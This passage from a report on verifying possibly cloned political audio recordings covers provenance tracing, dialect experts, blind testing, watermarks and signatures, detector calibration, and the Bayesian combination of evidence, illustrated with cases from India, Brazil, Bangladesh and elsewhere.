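Outside evidence therefore supports all three of Earshot's judgements, most strongly in the Brazilian case. But an organisation naturally picks good examples for its newsletter, so these three cases can't show how often its methods fail.

If a voice and the sounds around it share an echo, how strongly that suggests a genuine recording also depends on who might have made it. Few internet pranksters would play a cloned voice to a room full of people, but a state that wanted to embarrass Iran could. Suppose, with invented figures, that the echo is shared in 90% of genuine recordings of meetings, 10% of hasty fakes and 80% of fakes by an intelligence service. A shared echo then favours a genuine recording over a hasty fake by 9 to 1, but over an intelligence service's fake by only about 1.1 to 1.

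Earshot says that decisive evidence is rarely linguistic. Its three cases fit that view, as do the experiments in which listeners accepted clones that spoke a familiar dialect. However, Earshot specialises in sound, so it is likely to take on recordings that sound analysis can resolve. Pronunciation did expose a crude fake of Joe Biden in 2023. The Ukrainian fact-checkers StopFake played it to several native speakers of American English, who immediately noticed a wrong vowel in "patriot", according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*.

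General tips about language are less useful. Chijioke quotes Silas Jonathan, a Nigerian digital investigator, as saying that the pronunciation of gerunds is "always shaky" in audio deepfakes. If that were true, the listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study should have easily picked out clones wherever a word ended in *-ing*.

Earshot also calls for work with linguists who know the places concerned. They can help interpret the physical evidence. An examiner can measure a gap of a twentieth of a second but may need a linguist to determine whether it is a dropout, a cut or a glottal stop normal in Damascus speech. Whether a breath is in an odd place also depends on the dialect's grammar.

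### Where the file came from

Newsrooms can't prove that a politician never said something, so GIJN advises them to investigate where a clip came from and how it spread. The original file is the most useful thing they can obtain. It may contain the full conversation and the recording date, although a forger can alter the date. It also preserves faint sounds that messaging apps discard when people forward a recording.

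An examiner without the original recording may be unable to say whether the voice is the alleged speaker's. In 2024 The Wire's *Manipur Tapes* reports published recordings attributed to N. Biren Singh, then chief minister of the Indian state of Manipur, which had seen deadly ethnic violence the year before. A government laboratory reported in October 2025 that four exhibits showed signs of modification and tampering, so it gave no opinion on whether the voice was his. In an order apparently about the same dispute, the Supreme Court of India (2026) sent the laboratory the clips and further recordings, and asked it to test for editing before comparing the voices. Signs of editing don't prove that the words attributed to Singh were fabricated, because someone who leaks a secret recording may cut out their own voice to protect themselves.

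A genuine excerpt can also leave out important context. In 2021 someone leaked three hours of audio in which Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, complained about the Revolutionary Guards. The audio came from a seven-hour interview for an oral history project, according to USIP's *The Zarif Tape and the Fallout*. A listener with only the leak could not know what Zarif said in the other four hours.

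If nobody will hand over the original, a team can look for the first known posting. The first public poster isn't necessarily the forger, because an earlier copy may have circulated in a private group. The time of posting can also be a clue. A fake clip of a Slovak opposition leader appeared in 2023 just before a legally required two-day pause in campaigning, when journalists had little chance to rebut it. But people with genuine recordings also release them when they will do the most damage.

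The team then tries to establish the chain of possession, meaning everyone who held the file between its recording and publication. In the Maharashtra case, retired police officer Ravindranath Patil based his accusations on clips that cyber expert Gaurav Mehta had allegedly shared with him, according to ThePrint. The obvious next step would be to examine Mehta's phone and ask who made the recordings. In the Biden robocall case, NBC News traced the audio to a magician, who said he made it in less than 20 minutes for one dollar.

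Sometimes a team can find the speech a forger worked from, as a social media user did with the Omar al-Bashir clips. People don't repeat a long passage with exactly the same pauses, so a perfect match is very strong evidence of copying, even if a detector finds nothing.

Investigators can also check the events a speaker mentions. If the speaker mentions a bombing that happened two days after the supposed date of the recording, the date or the recording is false. A correct reference to a famous event proves little, because a forger could know about it too. Obscure details are more useful if they were not public when the clip appeared and investigators later confirm them.

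### Denials and admissions

A denial is usually weak evidence that a recording is fake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that politicians deny 98% of damaging fakes and 70% of damaging genuine recordings. A denial then favours a fake by only 98 to 70, or 1.4 to 1. Accepting the recording favours a genuine one by 30 to 2, or 15 to 1. Flávio Bolsonaro's response was informative because a denial would have been in his interest.

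A specific denial can be more valuable. If a cleric says he was in hospital on the day of the supposed conversation, a reporter can check the hospital's records.

### Signed records and watermarks

A signed origin record is meant to make some of this investigation unnecessary. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A recorder or editing program calculates a short code from the file's contents, adds details such as the time and device, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

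The standard covers audio, but manufacturers have mostly built it into cameras. Few people who secretly record a meeting will have a device that signs the file, and apps often strip the signature when someone uploads or forwards it. Most genuine leaks will therefore lack a signature, so its absence is little reason to suspect a clip. A valid signature doesn't prove that a voice is real, because a phone that signs its recordings will also sign a recording of a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker.

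Watermarks instead mark synthetic speech. Software such as Google's SynthID and Meta's AudioSeal adds an inaudible pattern that a matching program can detect. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark their output in a machine-readable way. But propagandists can use a system that doesn't add a watermark, or disable the watermark in one that does. The open-source program Chatterbox, which Gris and colleagues used in their Brazilian study, adds one by default, but anyone who can edit the code can remove that step. Heavy compression or re-recording can also damage a watermark.

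If 30% of the clones in circulation had a watermark that the team could detect, and no genuine recordings did, finding no watermark would lower the probability that a recording was cloned from 50% to about 41%. In practice, the team would need a separate detector for each company's watermark, so a negative result from one detector would lower that probability by even less.

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't always mean someone invented the words. A journalist may have cleaned up a genuine recording with software that marks its output, or a politician's allies could use a public tool to add a watermark to a genuine recording and discredit it. The team should look for the same watermark in the earliest copy of the file.

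## How should a verification team combine the evidence?

Suppose an editor has a 25-second clip attributed to a cleric from Suwayda. A dialect expert thinks the accent is wrong, a detector flags the voice as synthetic, and the cleric denies saying the words. The combined strength of this evidence depends on how the team obtained each piece.

No published procedure seems to cover the whole job, but forensic guidance and newsroom practice cover most of the parts:

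1. Secure the earliest and best copy of the recording.
2. Write down the rival explanations.
3. Trace the source.
4. Gather genuine speech by the named person that matches the clip in style and recording conditions.
5. Ask different people to examine the dialect, the voice and the recording without sharing results.
6. Combine the results.
7. Report the conclusion with its limits.

This order is an inference, not an established standard, and so is the blind dialect test in step 5.

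### Before anyone gives an opinion

The team should keep the original file untouched and give each examiner a copy. Even changing the file's format can alter a detector's score, as it did in the Brazilian tests. Conversion is often the first step in handling a recording at the Forensic Voice Centre in York, so Richard Rhodes and colleagues tested the conversion tools they use there (2025 IAFPA abstracts).

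Under the British forensic guidance *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, examiners weigh their findings under at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions. For a disputed clip, "the cleric's words" and "a clone" are not enough, because a stranger may be speaking or an editor may have rearranged the cleric's words. Writing down all four explanations before any results arrive keeps the team from later settling on whichever one suits it.

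DW Innovation's *Audio deepfakes* suggests asking what happens in a recording, who is speaking, who created the file, and where and when the event took place. Asking these questions takes little effort, and the answers can end the inquiry. If the forger has confessed or someone has found the broadcast he copied, the team doesn't need a vowel analysis. The answers also affect the team's starting estimate, since a clip from an account that has already posted three fakes deserves more suspicion than one from a witness who hands over her phone. But a team that has used the source in its starting estimate must not count it again as a separate clue.

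Reference speech is often the hardest thing to find. If the clip is a private phone call and the team has only a cleric's sermons to compare it with, it should look for radio phone-ins, family videos and voice messages. Passing a sermon through a phone line reproduces the sound of a call, but not how the cleric speaks in conversation.

### A blind test for dialect experts

The closest forensic practice to a blind dialect test is at the Forensic Voice Centre, where a reporting analyst and a checker each reach a conclusion in every voice comparison case. Rhodes and colleagues planned to present figures on how often the two agree, but the abstract doesn't include them. Agreement would not prove accuracy, since two experts can share a mistaken belief about a dialect, so a blind dialect test needs some clips whose origin the team already knows.

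The team also needs at least two people who grew up with the dialect and have linguistic training. If nobody has both, a native speaker can work with a linguist, much as Stanley Ellis consulted local people in Sunderland. For the cleric, the native speakers should come from Suwayda. If they think the voice sounds Damascene, someone from Damascus should hear it too, because people from Suwayda may be poor judges of whether a Damascus accent is real.

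The experts should not know what answer anyone expects. The coordinator asks them where the speaker probably grew up and why they think so, without naming the cleric or the clip's publisher or revealing the detector's result. This is difficult with a viral recording, because the experts may have already heard it, and the speaker may also mention his own village. The coordinator can cut out names and look for experts who haven't followed the story, and should ask each expert afterwards whether she recognised the recording.

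The team should mix the disputed clip with perhaps a dozen genuine recordings of similar length and sound quality. The speakers should include people from Suwayda, people from Damascus, and people who have lived in both. If an expert hears something wrong in half of the genuine Suwayda clips, her opinion of the disputed one is worth little. But because the sample is so small, even an expert who hears nothing wrong in ten genuine clips could still wrongly flag as many as 26% of genuine clips in the long run, at 95% confidence.

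Before discussing the clips, each expert writes down the features she noticed, with the word, the time and the form she would expect from a local speaker. A colleague can then check a note such as "glottal stop for qaf at seven seconds". If another expert heard only a dropout at that point, an audio examiner can measure the gap. The team keeps the original notes even if the experts change their minds after comparing them.

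"Cannot tell" has to be an acceptable answer, because a short clip may contain only one qaf, masked by a burst of noise. The team should treat that answer as no result, not as weak evidence that the recording is genuine.

The coordinator waits until then to name the cleric and play the reference recordings. The experts now have to judge whether this particular man would speak like this, so they need to know about his Damascene mother. Forensic scientists call this gradual release of information sequential unmasking.

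### Fitting a detector to the case

A detector's score also needs interpreting. In the same IAFPA collection, Finnian Kelly and colleagues, from a British speech technology company and the British and Canadian police, propose a framework for converting the score into a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares how probable the score would be if the speech were a deepfake with how probable it would be if the speech were human. To estimate it, the examiner needs genuine and fake recordings that are representative of the case.

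Kelly and colleagues describe two ways to choose those recordings. In the common-source approach, the recordings come from many people, and the team asks only whether the speech in the clip is human or fake. In the specific-source approach, they are all genuine recordings or clones of the speaker in the clip. For the cleric, the team would collect his real speech, clone it and see how the detector scores both. This fits the dispute more closely but requires a good supply of genuine recordings, so Kelly and colleagues expect the common-source approach to be more practical.

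The abstract leaves open whether an examiner should run the deepfake test before comparing speakers or combine the two. Either way, the examiner has to consider the recording device, noise, compression and length; the speaker's sex, age, language and accent; and the software that made the fake.

Malinka and colleagues, who tested the Czech examiners, set out what a laboratory should do with a detector:

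- Establish whether the disputed recording falls within the conditions for which someone has validated the detector.
- If it does, verify the detector's performance under those conditions and calibrate its score.
- If it doesn't, build a set of genuine and synthetic recordings of known origin that approximates the case, and use it to validate and calibrate the detector.
- If fakery may affect only part of the recording, test segments as well as the whole.
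- If representative recordings are unavailable, call the origin inconclusive, whatever the score.

Malinka and colleagues did not test this procedure, but they also want experts to report their conclusions about identity and origin separately. Their results support this. The speaker comparison software gave the four genuine Czech recordings likelihood ratios from 3.1 to 388 in favour of the named speaker. The four ElevenLabs recordings with one cloned sentence fell within that range, scoring from 6.6 to 85.7.

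### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. The editor first considers only two explanations, a clone and a genuine recording, and puts the odds of a clone at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The dialect expert then reports a mismatch, which has the ratio of 4.5 calculated earlier for an editor who doesn't know how a forger would have made the clone:

1/4 × 4.5 = 1.125

Odds of 1.125 to 1 are a probability of 53%. Next, the team runs a detector that catches 85% of clones and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If it flags the clip, the ratio is 85/10, or 8.5:

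1.125 × 8.5 ≈ 9.6

The probability of a clone is now about 90%. The table also shows how this changes if the detector is less accurate on this dialect, or if it doesn't flag the clip.

| Detector's result | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10% | 8.5 | about 90% |
| Flagged | 30% | 2.8 | about 76% |
| Not flagged | 10% | 0.17 | about 16% |

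The first two rows have the same clip and the same detector result, and differ only in how often the detector flags genuine speech in this dialect. The team has to measure that rate. If the detector flags 5 of 50 genuine recordings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, and the probability of a clone would then range from 97% down to 81%.

A speaker comparison does not belong in this calculation because its ratio does not test for cloning. One of the Czech clones received a ratio of 32.7. An editor who mistook that for evidence against cloning would cut her estimated probability of cloning from 53% to about 3%.

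The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that a stranger is speaking. Suppose the editor thinks a stranger from another region is as likely as a clone, so that the starting odds for genuine, clone and stranger are 4 to 1 to 1. In the earlier example, such a stranger produced a mismatch 80% of the time. The detector should flag him 10% of the time, as it would any other real speaker.

| Explanation | Before the tests | Mismatch, then flagged | Mismatch, not flagged |
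|---|---|---|---|
| The cleric, genuine | 67% | 7% | 19% |
| A clone of the cleric | 17% | 66% | 4% |
| A stranger | 17% | 27% | 77% |

When the team considered only two explanations, an unflagged clip looked 84% likely to be genuine. Adding a third explanation, that a stranger is speaking, lowers that probability to 19%. The team should therefore commission a speaker comparison, which can tell the cleric from a stranger.

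### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent both among genuine recordings and among clones. Within each group, clips with a mismatch must be no more likely than other clips to trigger the detector. Mismatches and flags may well still occur together in a mixed set of recordings, because clones cause both.

A bad phone line can easily break this condition, because it can make a dropout sound like a glottal stop and also make the detector flag a genuine recording. Suppose the detector flags 10% of genuine recordings overall but 60% of those in which the expert hears a mismatch, because most of those are bad calls. After a mismatch, a flag has a ratio of only 85/60, or about 1.4, and raises the probability of a clone from 53% to 61%, not 90%.

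Clones can violate the condition too. In the example, a mismatch is eight times as likely from a text-to-speech clone as from one driven by a native speaker. If the detector catches 95% of text-to-speech clones and 75% of speaker-driven ones, it still catches 85% on average, but it catches about 93% of clones that show a mismatch. A clip with a mismatch that the detector doesn't flag is then about 8% likely to be a clone, instead of 16%.

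An expert's report can also overlap with other evidence. If she knows that a detector has flagged a clip, she may listen until she finds a fault, and the team would then count the flag twice. Two experts who work separately still hear the same bad line, so two reports of a mismatch don't justify multiplying by 4.5 twice.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several detectors can overstate the evidence, because the same flaw may affect them all. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, ran 20 detection algorithms on the clip in which JD Vance seemed to complain about Elon Musk. All 20 found it likely fake, seven with a higher probability and 13 with a lower one, according to Poynter (2025). If the results were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of only 2, together they would favour a fake by about a million to one. Subrahmanian was much more cautious,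 concluding that the audio was likely fabricated and "possibly generated via artificial intelligence". He had first isolated the voice from heavy background noise, and all 20 algorithms could have reacted to any traces left by that processing.

One way to deal with overlapping evidence is to train each detector to look for a different fault. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five small detectors this way, for faults such as inconsistent pitch or an overly smooth spectrum. They converted each score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and added the results, which is the same as multiplying the ratios. This assumes the detectors are independent, which they call a practical approximation when each one examines a different aspect of the sound.

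The other way is to learn the weights from recordings of known origin. The software toolkit described in *WeDefense* (2026) can do this with a formula of the following kind, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two detectors' scores:

combined score = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂

If the two detectors largely repeat each other, the training reduces their combined weight. To include a dialect expert, a newsroom would need her judgements on hundreds of genuine and cloned clips that the detectors had also scored. Few newsrooms will ever have that data, so a more realistic precaution is to repeat the calculation with pessimistic error rates. If the verdict changes, the evidence doesn't support a firm conclusion.

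### People and detectors working together

A team could show the experts the detector's result and let them decide. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with cloned phone callers. Under its method, a suspicious caller has to do something that cloning software handles badly, such as whispering or cupping a hand over his mouth. A reporter could try that with a live source but not with a leaked clip.

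| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who saw the detector's verdict | 79.4% |
| People, with the detector deciding when they were unsure | 84.5% |
| Detector alone | 87.7% |

Mittal and colleagues found that people did better with the detector's help, but no combination of the two beat the detector alone. They nonetheless conclude that human intuition and machine precision complement each other. The detector's verdict corrected 45.4% of people's errors when it was right and misled them in 29.8% of cases when it was wrong.

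Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an arrangement that keeps the judgements separate. One person and an AI system each decide a case. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. The arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice on all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

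People who saw the AI's advice were too reluctant to change their answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas independent tie-breakers supported it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers did worse, rejecting its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. Using tie-breakers still worked better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but a detector may be right less often when it faces an unfamiliar dialect.

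None of the ten datasets contained audio, and the method depends on people who can do the task. If everyone's errors are independent, its accuracy is:

*hd* + *h*²(1 − *d*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*d*

Here *h* is each person's accuracy and *d* is the detector's. With a 90% accurate detector and people who are right 57% of the time, like Kirk's Scottish listeners, the team would be right about 77% of the time, which is worse than the detector alone. With people who are right 85% of the time, the team would reach 95%. Dialect experts are therefore more useful for providing evidence about the dialect than for voting on whether a voice is human.

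People may contribute more when recordings are poor. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, found that people clearly outperformed detectors on such videos and that combining the two worked best, because they made different mistakes. This may not carry over to bad phone calls, since a video also shows a face.

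Müller and Choong suggest sending clips to people when a detector is uncertain, but that would miss fakes that the detector confidently classifies as real.

### Deciding what to publish

An editor also has to decide how sure is sure enough. Negroni and colleagues give the standard rule, which weighs the evidence against the cost of each mistake. She should call a recording fake only if:

likelihood ratio > (cost of calling a genuine recording fake / cost of calling a fake genuine) × starting odds that it is genuine

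Suppose the clip may be evidence of a crime, and the editor thinks wrongly discrediting it would be nine times as harmful as wrongly accepting a fake. With starting odds of 4 to 1 that it is genuine, she needs a combined ratio above 9 × 4, or 36, to call it fake. The mismatch and the flag had a combined ratio of 4.5 × 8.5, or about 38, just enough. But if the detector's false alarm rate is 30%, the combined ratio is about 13, and she should not call the clip fake.

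In court, the examiner supplies the likelihood ratio and the court sets the threshold. A newsroom can have the dialect expert supply the ratio and the editor set the threshold, so that the expert doesn't soften her findings for fear of the consequences. The editor can also decline to give a verdict, an option the formula leaves out.

Genuine recordings can sound fake. GIJN points out that someone reading a script under extreme pressure, as hostages do, may sound unnatural. An armed group's hostage video is propaganda, but wrongly calling it a deepfake could lead people to doubt that the hostage is alive or in danger.

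On the night before an election, a team won't have time for a full blind test. It can still ask the publisher for the original file, ask the named speaker specific questions, run a detector whose false alarm rate it already knows, and get separate written notes from two people who know the dialect. Newsrooms can prepare months ahead by collecting reference speech for the main candidates and testing their detector on local dialects. GIJN describes a project by the human rights group WITNESS that gave under-resourced newsrooms access to about 40 specialists, though its capacity was limited.

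The resulting story doesn't have to say whether the clip is real. GIJN advises leading with a verified recording of what the candidate has said on the same subject and telling readers about the limits of detection tools. In the cleric's case, the newsroom could report that two specialists found the same unusual pronunciation, that a detector flagged the clip but also flags 30% of genuine recordings in this dialect, and that nobody has produced the original. Those details also make it harder for others to present doubts about the clip as proof that it is fake, as happened with the al-Ahli call.

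### Genuine recordings dismissed as AI

Congressman Randy Fine suggested that the mailbox video might be AI, although his own office had confirmed it was genuine. GIJN reports that politicians in India and Ethiopia have also dismissed genuine material in this way.

Usually, nobody on the politician's own side has already established whether a clip is real. In October 2026, a clip linked to the activist Manoj Jarange, about an alleged payment of 500 crore (5 billion) rupees, caused a row in the Indian state of Maharashtra. *Maharashtra Politics Erupts Over Manoj Jarange's ₹500 Crore Audio Clip* (Mhamunkar, 2026) reported that Atul Bhatkhalkar, a politician from the governing BJP, called it AI-generated. On 24 October, Deccan Chronicle's *Audio Clip Row* (2026) reported that the chief minister had ordered a forensic investigation. No result appears to be public, so the clip has not been proven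 to be either a fake or a real recording that was falsely denied.

If the person heard in a recording says it is AI, the team should test that claim like any other explanation. It can ask him which words are fake, where he was at the time, and whether he will provide recordings of his ordinary speech. If a detector finds no sign of cloning, that does not prove him wrong.

Investigators came closer to a full set of checks with a leaked phone call attributed to Sheikh Hasina, who was prime minister of Bangladesh during the deadly protests of July 2024. Bangladeshi police matched the voice with verified samples of hers, and the BBC separately sent the recording to Earshot, according to Dhaka Tribune. Earshot found no sign of editing and thought the speech was highly unlikely to be synthetic. Ittefaq reports that Earshot had examined the rhythm, intonation, breaths and background noise level.

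The police match made it less likely that the voice was a stranger's, and Earshot's work made it less likely that the call was cloned or edited. Toby Cadman, a British lawyer, told the BBC that other evidence corroborated the recordings, but he was advising the tribunal that was hearing cases against Hasina. The leaker remained unidentified. Earshot also thought that someone had probably recorded the call as it played over a speaker in a room, and replaying a clone this way can hide it from an automatic detector.

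A spokesperson for Hasina's party said the party could not confirm whether the recording was authentic. The party did not say that the recording was AI-generated, so investigators had no claim to test.
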